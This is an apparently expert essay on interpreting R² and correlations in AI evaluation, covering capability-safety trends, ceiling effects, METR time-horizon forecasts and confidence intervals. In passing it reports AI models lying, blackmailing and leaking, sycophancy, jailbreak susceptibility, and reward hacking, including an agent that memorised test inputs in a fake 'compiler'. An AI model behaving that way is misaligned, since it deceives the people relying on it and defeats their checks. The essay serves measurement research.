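The UK AI Security Institute attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort developers put into them, and it has better evidence for this than the R². Its experts needed 10 minutes to find a jailbreak that worked across many biological misuse requests on one leading system, and over 7 hours on another that was released six months later with more layers of protection.

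The negative correlation between honesty and compute in *The MASK Benchmark* is too strong to explain by sampling error if the 27 models are independent. But the models come from only five families, and one family with large models and little honesty training could produce much of the correlation. Weak models may also have fewer chances to lie, because a model can lie only about facts it has learned. In the same study, accuracy correlated with compute at 0.87. The wide range of compute probably strengthened both correlations.

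Wang and colleagues first studied 21 models and found a correlation of -0.44 between capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks. With 19 more models, the correlation was -0.16. The relationship may not have weakened as newer models arrived, because the 95 per cent interval for the change runs from -0.25 to 0.78, which includes zero. A narrow range of capability is unlikely to explain the weak correlation, because GPQA scores in the larger group had a standard deviation of 18 points.

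A model's developer seems to matter more than its capability here. Among three models with similar capability scores, o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaks 99 per cent of the time, Grok-4.3 70 per cent and DeepSeek-V3 19 per cent. Wang and colleagues estimate that, after adjusting for capability, differences between developers account for roughly a third of the remaining variation on this measure and more than half under jailbreaks.

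They also calculated correlations within each developer's models, which ranged from 0.71 for Anthropic to -1.00 for Mistral. These are hard to interpret because each developer had only four to eight models. Two unrelated rankings of four models are identical or exactly reversed 8 per cent of the time.

The highest correlation in the table comes from the fewest models. *SycoPhantasy* states that size explains 92.7 per cent of the variance in sycophancy, but its correlation and p-value imply a sample of six models. The interval for R² runs from 0.48 to 0.99. The relationship could be real in that group, but six models are too few to separate the effect of size from differences in training.

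The result is also the opposite of that of Ren and colleagues, who found more sycophancy in more capable chat models. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) supports the newer result, reporting a correlation of -0.73 between accuracy and sycophancy. In *SyPS* (2026), the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, was the least sensitive to social cues in a prompt, but sensitivity varied widely among models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Developers may have reduced sycophancy in their larger models since 2024, or the tests may measure different things.

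*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks and found that capability benchmarks with the same label ranked models consistently, while safety benchmarks with the same label did not. It suggests that many safety concepts have several dimensions. A correlation between capability and scores on one test of sycophancy or honesty may therefore not hold for another test with the same label.

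### Floors, ceilings and the chance to misbehave

Safety scores often bunch at one end of the scale, because most models refuse an obviously harmful request and few cheat on an easy task. Suppose capability and underlying safety are normally distributed and correlate at 0.60. The measured correlation falls to 0.51 if half the models reach the maximum safety score, and to 0.31 if nine in ten do.

Wang and colleagues ran into this problem with their jailbreak test. When they used a single jailbreak, 11 of 22 models refused every request. After adjustment for capability, the scores correlated at 0.50 with AgentHarm, a benchmark of whether agents carry out harmful tasks. When they averaged over three jailbreaks, no model was at the ceiling, and the correlation rose to 0.72. By the calculation above, the ceiling alone would reduce 0.72 only to about 0.62. The rest of the gap is probably due to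 differences between the jailbreaks, or to chance.

A floor effect causes the same difficulty in studies of reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in a test instead of doing the task. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), models did this in 0 to 13.9 per cent of attempts, and many were close to zero. For five of them, including two at exactly zero, the correlation between task success and reward hacking is -0.93. But all five rates are below 1 per cent, so the correlation reflects differences that hardly matter in practice and that a few more incidents could change.

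Some measures of misbehaviour also have capability built in. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents tests that they could see and kept other tests hidden. They define the reward hacking gap as

gap = score on visible tests - score on hidden tests

The gap between visible and hidden test scores shrinks as models' MMLU scores rise. But nearly every model scored close to the maximum on the visible tests, so the gap is almost a constant minus the hidden score. Its correlation with MMLU is then the correlation between MMLU and hidden test scores, with the sign reversed.

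Zhao and colleagues argue that the gap still measures hacking, because the hidden tests only combine features that the visible tests check one at a time, so a genuine implementation should pass both. They also found blatant cheating, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. But a weak model that honestly tries to build a database and can't make its parts work together gets the same gap as one that cheats. The trend is therefore good evidence that stronger models write better software, but weaker evidence that they are less inclined to cheat.

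More capable models may also have less reason to cheat on a fixed set of problems, because they can solve more of them without a shortcut. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that reward hacking generally fell as models solved more of its programming problems, but acknowledges that the behaviour may have moved to harder tasks instead of becoming rarer. Comparing models on problems that each of them fails about half the time would give them more equal reason to cheat.

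### Ten similar frontier models

Suppose an evaluator tests ten frontier models with similar capability and finds a correlation of exactly zero between capability and a safety score. To get an interval for a correlation r from n models, statisticians usually convert it to

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 - r))

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n - 3). For ten models this is 0.378, so the 95 per cent interval for z is -0.74 to 0.74. Converting back gives a correlation between -0.63 and 0.63. The true R² among models like these could be anything up to 0.40.

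The possible relationships look larger when expressed as slopes. If the standard deviation is 2.5 ECI points for capability, as in the second analyst's sample, and 10 percentage points for safety, the 95 per cent interval around the fitted slope of zero runs from -3.3 to 3.3 percentage points of safety per ECI point. At the rate of progress that Epoch AI measured after April 2024, the frontier gains 10 ECI points in about eight months. If the relationship stayed linear, the safety score could fall or rise by 33 percentage points over that time without contradicting the evaluator's data.

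The next table lists possible true correlations among such models. For each one, it shows the correlation it would imply in a group with four times the spread of capability, and how often a study of ten models would detect the original correlation at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

| True correlation among similar models | Correlation with four times the spread | Chance that ten models reveal it |
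|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.37 | 6% |
| 0.30 | 0.78 | 13% |
| 0.50 | 0.92 | 31% |
| 0.63 | 0.96 | 50% |

A correlation of 0.30 among similar models would correspond to a strong trend over several years, but a study of ten models would miss it about seven times in eight. Detecting it 80 per cent of the time would take about 85 models. Wang and colleagues calculate that with 18 models, a correlation would have to be 0.62 to be detected that often. All these figures assume that the models are independent, so a sample with several models from each developer would be less informative.

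Small samples can also produce spurious correlations. Wang and colleagues initially saw a correlation of -0.64 between two safety benchmarks among seven models, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety. With 18 models it was 0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, the correlation was at least 0.5 in magnitude a quarter of the time.

*PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of about 0.10 between general quality and safety, and concluded that capability is "largely decoupled" from a model's propensity for unsafe behaviour. But even with 20 independent models, the 95% confidence interval would run from -0.36 to 0.52, which is too wide to rule out a substantial average trend. The paper's examples of highly rated models with very different safety scores do show that capability doesn't guarantee safety.

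### When safety training improves along with capability

A high correlation can also mislead if the sample mixes old and new models. shash42, who later criticised METR's plot, raised this objection to the safetywashing study. More capable models usually came out later, when developers knew more about making models safe, so better safety training could have caused the correlation.

Suppose capability has no effect on resistance to attack. Models are released at a steady rate over four years, during which capability rises by 15 ECI points a year and better safety training adds 15 points a year to the resistance score. Individual models vary around these trends with a standard deviation of 5 points for capability and 10 for resistance, and the two variations are independent. Capability and resistance would then have a correlation of 0.83 across the whole sample and zero among models released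 on the same day.

The fitted line would predict 0.92 more points of resistance for each additional ECI point. A developer who skipped safety training for the next model because of this prediction would get none of that gain. As with other pairs of trends over time, controlling for release date would help, but it would not account for differences in effort between developers at any one time.

The same problem affects negative correlations. shash42 pointed out that if developers began removing hazardous knowledge from their most capable models, the correlation between capability and safety on WMDP could turn positive. Someone could also lower a benchmark's correlation with capability by including more models in the sample that had received special safety training.

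In reply, adamk agreed that the correlations depend on the set of models and said that the paper doesn't claim they will persist. adamk and colleagues had noted in their post that TruthfulQA used to correlate less with scale among weaker models. adamk suggested calculating correlations among models trained with similar methods, or even within one family. This makes it easier to separate the effects of capability from those of safety training, but it leaves few models and often a narrow range of capability.

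Comparing two versions of one model avoids some of these difficulties. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) compares DeepSeek-V3, which exploited flaws in 0.6 per cent of cases on a reward hacking benchmark, with R1-Zero, a variant with additional reinforcement learning, which did so in 13.9 per cent. The difference suggests that later training can change behaviour a great deal without a larger base model. *EvalSafetyGap* treats this as suggestive evidence about one model family and does not infer a general effect of scale from differences in reward hacking between models.

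## What a low R² can and cannot show

A low R² can mean that two variables have little to do with each other. It can also come from a sample that covers a narrow range of the predictor, noisy outcomes, an inaccurate predictor or a curved relationship fitted with a straight line. R² alone can't distinguish these causes, but the slope, its confidence interval and a plot of the residuals often can.

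### Misreadings of a low R²

A low R² doesn't mean that an effect is small. Abelson (1985), in *A Variance Explanation Paradox*, asked psychologists at Yale how much of the variance in whether a major league baseball player gets a hit in one turn at bat comes from differences in skill. The median of 61 guesses was 25 per cent. The typical player gets a hit 27 per cent of the time, and Abelson put the standard deviation of players' true averages at 2.5 percentage points, so the answer is

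R² = 0.025² / (0.27 × 0.73) = 0.003

or about a third of 1 per cent. Even in a comparison of players who get hits 32 and 22 per cent of the time, skill explains only 1.3 per cent of the variance. Skill matters because players bat many times. Over 500 turns, most of the luck averages out, and differences in skill would account for about 61 per cent of the variance in batting averages.

Yes-or-no outcomes are hard to predict one at a time, as the biostatistician James Hanley stressed in a 1986 response to Abelson. *Cautions in Interpreting Variance Explained* cites a finding that aspirin roughly halved the risk of a heart attack but explained only 0.11 per cent of the variance. Rare failures of AI agents would show a similar pattern. Suppose one agent deletes files by mistake on 2 per cent of tasks and another on 1 per cent. The choice of agent explains only 0.17 per cent of the variance in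 these accidents, but the second agent would cause 1,000 fewer of them over 100,000 tasks.

A low R² does not mean that the fitted curve is wrong, because a narrow range lowers R² even when the line is exactly right. King's *How Not to Lie with Statistics* (1986) describes two plots by the political scientist Christopher Achen that have equal scatter around the line but R² values of 0.2 and 0.5.

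A clear trend can also have a low R². Shalizi (2015), in *F-Tests, R2, and Other Distractions*, fitted a line to daily deaths in Chicago against temperature. The figures imply an R² of 0.14, but with more than 5,000 days of data the slope is 28 times its standard error. The true standard error is probably larger because deaths on neighbouring days are related, but the trend would be clear even if that error were several times larger.

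When two groups are compared, the one with the higher R² can have the smaller slope. Williams (2015), in *Computing R2/Evils of R2*, gives an example in which both groups have a noise variance of 27. The first group has a slope of 3 and a predictor variance of 4, which give an R² of 0.57. The second has a slope of 2 and a predictor variance of 16, which give an R² of 0.70. If the second group's predictor variance is 9 instead, both groups have an R² of 0.57 despite their different slopes.

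### Misreadings of a high R²

In 1973, the statistician Francis Anscombe published four small datasets to show why people should plot their data. Each has 11 points, and each gives almost exactly the same fitted line, y = 3 + 0.5x, with an R² of 0.67. Their plots look completely different:

- In the first, the points scatter around a straight line.
- In the second, they lie on a smooth curve that rises and then starts to fall.
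- In the third, ten points lie almost exactly on a line with a slope of about 0.35, and one point far above it pulls the fitted slope up to 0.5.
- In the fourth, ten points have the same x value, so the slope depends entirely on the eleventh.

The residual standard deviation is also about 1.24 in all four, so reporting it with the slope would not reveal the problem.

The second dataset also shows the danger of extrapolating. Its x values run from 4 to 14. At x = 19, the straight line predicts a y of 12.5, while a parabola that fits the points almost perfectly predicts 1.1. A straight line can have an even higher R² on data that it describes badly. In a simulation by Shalizi, a straight line had an R² of 0.745, even though the true curve fell and then rose steeply, and the noise grew with the height of the curve.

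A high R² doesn't establish a causal link either. As Shalizi points out, predicting y from x gives the same R² as predicting x from y. The easiest way to get a high R² is to use a predictor that is nearly the same thing as the outcome, as King mockingly advises researchers to do. The R² of 0.99 between models' time horizons and their average scores on METR's tasks is partly an example of this, because METR calculates both from the same attempts.

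R² values aren't comparable across different transformations of an outcome, so a higher R² for the logarithm of time horizon than for time horizon itself wouldn't show that the logarithmic fit was better. The University of Virginia Library simulated data for which taking the logarithm of the outcome was the right choice, but doing so lowered R² slightly, from 0.061 to 0.054.

Some statisticians conclude that R² is almost useless. Kellermann's *Fun with R2* collects several of their comments. The econometrician Arthur Goldberger wrote that "a high R2 is not evidence in favor of the model" and that a low one isn't evidence against it. Achen called R² a "Mulligan Stew" of causal strength, goodness of fit and the predictor's variance, and preferred to report slopes and the standard error of the regression. King accepts R² as a rough way to compare equations that predict the same outcome, though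 Shalizi replies that mean squared errors work just as well. After a critic, Robert Luskin, described ways to get useful information from R², King accepted that some of the earlier points needed qualifying in *'Truth' Is Stranger Than Prediction, More Questionable Than Causal Inference* (1991).

Williams takes the milder view that a low R² is a reason to look for poor measurement, missing variables or a wrongly specified model. This view is more useful for reading other people's results, because R² is often the only statistic they report.

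### Finding the cause of a low R²

The next table shows how R² changes when one feature of the first analyst's data is changed at a time. In the original data, capability predicted scores on a programming test with a slope of 0.8. Four of the changes reduce R² from 0.64 to about 0.3.

| Change | Standard deviation of measured capability | Fitted slope | Residual standard deviation | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
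| None | 10 | 0.80 | 6 | 0.64 |
| Models are more alike | 5 | 0.80 | 6 | 0.31 |
| Test scores are noisier | 10 | 0.80 | 12 | 0.31 |
| Capability is measured with error | 14.1 | 0.40 | 8.2 | 0.32 |
| Scores rise and then fall with capability | 10 | 0.80 | 12 | 0.31 |
| Capability has no effect | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Narrowing the predictor's range and adding noise to the outcome both leave the expected slope unchanged, but only the noise widens the scatter around the fitted line. An analyst can recognise either by comparing the fit with one from a dataset that has a wider range or less noise.

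Error in the predictor flattens the line. Suppose the capability index equals a model's true capability plus a random error that is unrelated to anything else. Then

fitted slope = true slope × Var(x) / (Var(x) + Var(error))

where x is true capability. The fraction is the predictor's reliability, and R² shrinks by the same fraction. In the table, the errors have a standard deviation of 10 points, as large as the real differences between models. The reliability is therefore 0.5, and the slope falls from 0.8 to 0.4. Dividing the fitted slope by the reliability recovers the true slope. Someone who only wants to predict test scores from equally inaccurate index values should use the flatter slope as it stands.

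The curved case has the same slope, residual standard deviation and R² as the noisy one, so only the pattern of the residuals distinguishes them. In the curved case, scores peak about 5 points above average capability. Models within 10 points of the average tend to lie above the fitted line, and models further away in either direction tend to lie below it. Fitting a parabola would raise R² to 0.83 and cut the residual standard deviation back to 6, whereas in the noisy case it would barely change either figure.

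If capability has no effect, the slope will be close to zero, but the width of its interval matters too. With 40 models and the full spread of capability, a fitted slope of zero would have a 95 per cent interval from -0.19 to 0.19, which rules out anything like 0.8. With a quarter of the spread, the interval would be four times as wide, and the analyst would learn very little. Shalizi recommends looking at the interval because a non-significant slope can mean either that there is no signal or that the data are too weak to show one.

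These causes often occur together. If the index has errors of 3 points, the fitted slope in the first analyst's sample is 0.73. Among models whose true capabilities are spread only a quarter as widely, the slope falls to 0.33. Narrowing the range therefore preserves the slope only if the predictor's errors are small relative to the remaining range.

For example, under the random timing errors assumed earlier for HCAST, a task's recorded length is typically off by about 0.6 doublings. Over METR's full range of task lengths, these errors flatten the slope by only 1 or 2 per cent. This fits a METR author's report that adding random noise to the human times hardly changed the results. In a new suite where every task truly took between 1 and 4 hours, the same errors would cut the slope roughly in half.

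### Price and success on SWE-Lancer

SWE-Lancer is a benchmark of freelance software jobs, each with a price. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* found no significant correlation between a job's price range and the success rate of OpenAI's o1. This surprised METR, because the benchmark seems to test similar skills to HCAST, where longer tasks are clearly harder. In January 2026, a METR author wrote that price should be a decent proxy for the hours an engineer would need, and that the reason for the result was still unknown.

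Prices and test results could separate some of the possible explanations but not all of them:

| Possible explanation | Evidence that would show it | Are prices and results enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Prices vary too little | A small spread of prices on a logarithmic scale | Yes |
| There are too few jobs | A wide interval for the slope | Yes |
| The relationship is curved, or o1 fails nearly everything | Success rates in each price range | Yes |
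| Expensive jobs are of a different kind | A slope within each kind of job | Only if someone sorts the jobs by kind |
| Price is a poor measure of working time | Times for people doing a sample of the jobs | No |
| Longer jobs are no harder for o1 | The same human times | No |

Suppose the results covered 200 jobs, prices had a standard deviation of 1.5 doublings, and o1 did equally well at every price. The 95 per cent interval for the slope would extend about 4.2 percentage points per doubling of price on either side of zero. This would rule out a drop of 7.7 points per doubling, as in HCAST, but not a drop half as steep, which is what we would expect if only half of the variance in log price reflected working time. The analyst could then rule out a narrow price range as the cause but would still need human times to choose between the last two explanations.

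For now, the SWE-Lancer result is good evidence against using price to measure difficulty, but weak evidence against using human time. METR concludes that a "task value horizon" would probably be meaningless on this benchmark and suggests instead tracking the share of the money a model earns, or its plain success rate.

### METR's rule for excluding benchmarks

The same study estimated time horizons on nine existing benchmarks, including mathematics contests, science questions and computer use. Apart from an allowance for guessing on multiple-choice questions, it used the model

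log-odds of success = β × log₂(time horizon / task length)

A larger β means success depends more strongly on task length. Each doubling of length multiplies the odds of failure by e^β, where e is about 2.718. On METR's own tasks, β averages roughly 0.6, so a model would succeed at 8 per cent of tasks 16 times as long as its time horizon. If β were 0.25, it would succeed at 27 per cent of them.

METR left a benchmark out of its main analysis when more than half of the models on it had a β below 0.25, because it judged the relationship too weak for a time horizon to mean much. Video-MME, a test of questions about videos, shows why. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7 per cent of questions correctly on videos shorter than 2 minutes and 67.4 per cent on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR calculated that its success rate would fall below half only on videos longer than 1,000 minutes, far longer than any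 in the test.

METR also checked whether irrelevant footage was hiding the effect of length. It ran GPT-4o-mini on the 3,000 questions of CG-Bench, which marks the parts of each video that a question depends on. Success fell by 0.9 percentage points per doubling of the relevant footage, with a 95 per cent interval from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 0.3. These figures imply an R² of about 0.0007, not much lower than the 0.0011 for aspirin. But here the slope itself is close to zero, and the interval is narrow enough to exclude a slope like HCAST's, so the length of relevant footage had little or no effect on success, at least for that model.

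Excluding benchmarks in this way is reasonable for estimating how fast time horizons grow, because a time horizon that depends on extreme extrapolation isn't informative. A cut-off based on β is also better than one based on R², since a narrow range of task lengths doesn't by itself lower the expected value of β. But a narrow range does make the estimate of β less precise, and errors in the human times lower it, so a benchmark could miss the cut-off because its data are poor.

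But the rule could hide counterexamples to the broader claim that longer tasks are harder for AI in every domain. It selects benchmarks by their results, so someone who looked only at the main chart would never see a benchmark where the claim had clearly failed. METR reduces this risk by discussing the video benchmarks and SWE-Lancer. It also points out that video length isn't the same as human working time, because people can skip through a video. The video results are therefore counterexamples only when video length is used as the proxy, and nobody has shown that human working time would fail too.

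METR also left out a few individual models with a β below 0.25. On GPQA Diamond, the science benchmark, length seemed to matter a lot for GPT-4 Turbo but little for the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. METR found that the relationship weakens as the benchmark saturates. Omitting low-β models removes unreliable time horizons from the trend, but it can also remove the best models.

Benchmarks that publish only overall scores leave a larger gap in the evidence. METR can't estimate β from those scores, so it assumed 0.6, the value from its own tasks. It also can't apply the exclusion rule to these benchmarks or use their results to test whether longer tasks are harder. METR lists OSWorld and WebArena, two tests of computer use, among the benchmarks that need results for individual tasks.

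The assumed β also affects the estimated rate of progress. Suppose every task in a benchmark takes a minute, and the best score rises from 27 to 73 per cent. The time horizon has doubled 3.3 times if β is 0.6 and eight times if it is 0.25, so assuming 0.6 when the true β is 0.25 would understate progress. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark whose true β is well above 0.6, METR found that assuming 0.6 made progress look faster than it was.

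### When a low R² is bad news

A low R² is evidence against a claim that a variable predicts single cases well, if the sample covers the range that matters for the decision. Suppose a model has a time horizon of 2 hours and a β of 0.6, and a manager must decide which tasks of 1 to 4 hours to give it. The predicted success rate falls from 65 per cent for 1-hour tasks to 35 per cent for 4-hour tasks. If the tasks are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, length explains about 3 per cent of the variance in the outcomes of single attempts.

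If the manager delegates only tasks with at least a 90 per cent chance of success, they can't use length to identify any suitable tasks in that range, though length would support delegating tasks of up to about 10 minutes. The high R² across METR's full range doesn't help, because the manager isn't choosing between a 10-second task and an 8-hour one. The METR author similarly notes that some tasks are worth automating only if the success rate is 98 per cent or more.

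A low R² from a large enough sample also refutes the claim that a predictor accounts for most of the variation within a particular group. With 200 independent models and an R² of 0.05, the 95 per cent interval extends up to about 0.12. It would be wrong to say that capability largely determines safety among models like those, even if the slope over a wider range were steep.

The manager might still find task length useful for deciding which tasks to give the model. If there are 1,000 tasks of 1 to 4 hours and staff can do half of them, the model would complete about 287 of the shorter half or 213 of the longer half. An R² of 0.03 is too low to predict confidently whether the model will succeed at any one task, but assigning tasks by length can still lead to 74 more finished tasks.

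## Reporting evidence for a trend

Reporting a few extra numbers would settle most disputes about why an R² is high or low. This table lists them, with values from the first analyst's sample of 40 models.

| What to report | Example | What it tells a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Slope with its interval | 0.8 points per ECI point (0.61 to 0.99) | How much the outcome changes, and how precisely the data show it |
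| Residual standard deviation | 6 percentage points | How far a typical model lies from the line |
| Range and spread of the predictor | ECI from 112 to 157, standard deviation 10 | Where the evidence stops, and which other R² values are comparable |
| How tasks and models were chosen | All models with public scores | Whether selection could have changed the slope |
| Level of averaging | One model's score on the whole test | Whether the fit concerns models, tasks or single attempts |
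| Prediction interval for a new case | About 12 points either way | How wrong a forecast for one model could be |

A reader can use the slope, the residual standard deviation and the predictor's spread to calculate R² for this sample or for one with a different spread, but can't recover those three numbers from R² alone.

The choice of models matters most when data are missing. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, tried to relate training compute to capability using public records of 62 AI systems. Compute estimates existed for 43 systems and METR time horizons for 26, but only seven had both. None of the 35 open-weight systems had a time horizon, and 19 of the 27 closed ones had no compute estimate. A line fitted to the seven could have a high R² and still predict the other systems poorly.

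Costa also wants forecasters to report the benchmark's version, each model's tools and computing budget, and how far their sources depend on one another. The version matters because a new one can stretch the scale. Costa compared seven models' time horizons on METR's original and expanded task suites and found that each doubling on the original suite corresponded to 1.21 doublings on the expanded one (95 per cent interval 1.02 to 1.39). For models since 2023, the original suite gives a doubling time of 165 days. The change of scale alone would shorten that to 137 days, and the expanded suite gives 131, so most of the apparent speed-up could come from the change of suite.

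### Confidence and prediction intervals

A confidence interval for a fitted line covers uncertainty about the average outcome at a given value of the predictor. A prediction interval covers a single new case, so it also includes the scatter around the line. Seven models with estimates in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) show the difference.

| Model | Release date | Time horizon (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
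| GPT-4 (March version) | March 2023 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4 (November version) | November 2023 | 3.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 101 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 |

A straight line fitted to the logarithm of time horizon has an R² of 0.96 and a doubling time of 138 days (95 per cent interval 111 to 181). The residual standard deviation is 0.60 doublings, a factor of 1.5. For a date that lies d days from the average release date, the two standard errors are

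line: s√(1/n + d²/S)

new model: s√(1 + 1/n + d²/S)

Here s is the residual standard deviation, n is the number of models and S is the sum of their squared distances from the average date. With seven models, a 95 per cent interval extends 2.57 standard errors either way.

For early February 2026, the line gives a time horizon of 7.1 hours. The confidence interval runs from 3.7 to 14 hours and the prediction interval from 2 to 25 hours, and an R² of 0.96 alone doesn't show how wide either one is. If the line were fitted to thousands of models with the same scatter, the confidence interval would shrink to almost nothing, but the prediction interval would still run from about 3 to 16 hours.

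Claude Opus 4.6 came out that month with a time horizon of about 12 hours, 1.7 times the line's value and well within the prediction interval. The comparison makes the line look slightly less accurate than it was, because METR corrected a mistake in its method between the two sets of estimates. The interval assumes that the trend continues and that new models scatter around it as the old ones did, so it doesn't account for a sudden change in the rate of progress.

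### Stronger tests

The most convincing test of a trend is whether it predicts results that were unknown when it was fitted. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored a survey in which 421 people forecast the best benchmark scores at the end of 2025. The starting scores below include OpenAI's o3, announced shortly before.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Actual score | Forecast error |
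|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | +7.1 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | -20.0 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | -12.6 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | -0.7 |

The forecasts missed by 10 percentage points on average. A forecast of no change would have missed by 30, so the forecasters knew something about the rate of progress. On SWE-bench Verified, though, they did only slightly better than a forecast of no change.

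Another forecast for the same benchmark did worse than the rule. When the best score was 72 per cent, AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, predicted 85 per cent by mid-2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* gives the actual figure as 74.5 per cent. The forecast was therefore off by 10.5 points, while predicting no change would have been off by 2.5.

The latest result is a harder baseline to beat than the average of past results. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) found that using the latest result instead of the average cut errors by about a third in yearly forecasts and a fifth in monthly ones. A trend line should at least predict better than the latest result does.

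Forecasts can also be too low. In early 2026, Cotra noted that the long-run trend implied a best time horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. About a month after making forecasts for software engineering, Cotra considered them much too conservative.

Refitting on part of the range tests whether the slope depends on a few distant points. In the seven-model example, the two versions of GPT-4 are over a year older than the rest. Without them, R² is 0.92 and the doubling time is 118 days, with an interval of 76 to 257 days. The 2025 models therefore fit the longer trend, but the interval is too wide to show whether progress sped up. Analysts should choose the subranges before looking at the results, since some subrange of a noisy dataset will nearly always look different.

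Correlations from two groups are comparable only if the groups have similar spreads. Suppose capability and a safety score correlate at 0.70 among open-weight models and 0.37 among closed ones. The same slope and scatter would produce both correlations if capability had a standard deviation of 10 points among the open-weight models and 4 among the closed ones. The analyst could drop open-weight models outside the closed models' range, check that the standard deviations now match, and compare the correlations again. Comparing the two slopes is simpler and uses all the data.

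Adding a control shows how much of a correlation comes from a third variable. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), which tests how well models forecast events in simulated worlds, ranked models much as two real-world forecasting leaderboards did, with correlations of 0.90 and 0.86, but agreed less with a third, at 0.37. After adjustment for ECI, a measure of general capability, the correlations were 0.59, 0.67 and -0.25, and all three 95 per cent intervals included zero. The paper describes this as consistent with a forecasting ability beyond general capability, but it is equally consistent with no such ability.

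Model size is another common control. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, looked for the hidden abilities behind scores on a set of reasoning tasks. Using the usual statistical method, Kearns found one dominant factor, which seemed to be mostly a proxy for size. Kearns then fitted a statistical model in which size affects abilities, and abilities affect scores with some measurement error. The dominant factor disappeared, and the new statistical model predicted scores on held-out tasks better than an existing method based on scaling laws.

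A control can remove part of the effect under study. If larger models forecast better because they are more capable in general, adjusting for capability hides much of the benefit of size. The report should therefore give the slope with and without the control.

Finally, researchers can widen the range when they design a study. Costa calculates that detecting a 10 per cent distortion between METR's two suites would take about 31 models measured on both, if their time horizons were as spread out as those of the original seven. Doubling that spread would cut the number of models to roughly a quarter. Researchers may need to widen the range again as models improve, because METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the expanded suite as nearly saturated.

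### METR's checks on its own trend

METR's work on time horizons includes several of these tests. Its intervals come from a bootstrap, a method that estimates uncertainty by redrawing the data many times. Kwa and colleagues redrew at three levels:

1. They drew task families at random, with replacement, so that some appeared more than once and others not at all.
2. Within each family drawn, they redrew the tasks in the same way.
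3. For each task, they redrew the model's attempts.

They then recalculated the time horizons and the trend, and repeated the whole process 10,000 times. The interval is the middle 95 per cent of the results.

Drawing whole families matters because tasks in a family are similar, such as making crossword puzzles of different sizes. If a model's results on 20 such tasks correlate at 0.5 with one another, their average carries about as much information as the average of two unrelated tasks. Treating all 20 as independent would make the interval far too narrow.

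Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the original suite, with a 95 per cent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a note on the method's limitations, a METR author says they have no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The upper limit is further from the estimate than the lower one because the suite has few long tasks.

Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises all of their estimates. Suppose two models' estimates each have a standard error of 0.8 doublings, and the errors correlate at 0.8. The difference between the models then has a standard error of 0.5 doublings, compared with 1.1 if the errors were independent. A report that compares two models should give an interval for the difference.

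Kwa and colleagues also tested how much their forecast of when the time horizon would reach one month of work (167 hours) changed as they varied the tasks, attempts, models, weights and human times in turn. The 80 per cent interval for that date was about two years wide and centred on mid-2029. Using only the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 moved the central estimate to 2027.

The forecast depends much more on the slope than on the level. If we start from o1's time horizon of 39 minutes and assume a doubling time of 218 days, a model would reach a time horizon of one month in 4.8 years. If every time horizon were really half as long, that would add only 0.6 years. If the doubling time were twice as long, it would add another 4.8 years.

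Kwa and colleagues checked their trend against earlier models because their first data were limited. They initially had nine models from 2023 and 2024, whose time horizons doubled about every six months. For the 2024 models alone, the doubling time was about three months. Adding the SWAA tasks let them include GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and compare the longer trend with the recent one. With two newer models added, the recent data gave a doubling time of 172 days, compared with 207 days for the whole period, a difference within the margin of error.

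This was a real test, because the older models could have been far off the line, but it wasn't a very strict one. If the two trend lines cross in mid-2024, the recent trend puts GPT-2's time horizon at about a quarter of the value on the longer trend. The recent trend was uncertain enough to be compatible with a gap that large, and with many other results.

### What METR's checks missed

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in the curve fitting that had made the curves too flat. Correcting it lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20 per cent. The original bootstrap couldn't have revealed the mistake, because every redrawn dataset went through the same faulty calculation.

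The analysis also fitted other curves for Claude Opus 4.6, and the time horizon estimates differed by a factor of about 1.5. With the logistic curve, changing the data so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes lowered, rather than raised, its time horizon, from 12 hours to 9. This happened because the logistic curve approaches almost certain success on very easy tasks, so a few failures there flatten it and push the 50 per cent point towards longer tasks. Leaving out METR's public tasks lowered the estimate from 12 hours to about 7, mostly because the model did very well on the RE-Bench problems.

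To compare the curves, METR left out one task family at a time and predicted its results from the others. A logistic curve with the same steepness for every AI model predicted these results best. Accuracy on left-out tasks is a better reason to prefer a curve than a high R² on the data used to fit it.

METR also treats the human times as exact when it calculates its published intervals. It estimates that correcting for errors in these times could lower the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 25 to 40 per cent, but is very unsure of this. ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in human times and found that the intervals for time horizons widened by 14 per cent, while doubling times moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation. Counting people's failed attempts as well raised time horizons by 28 to 47 per cent.

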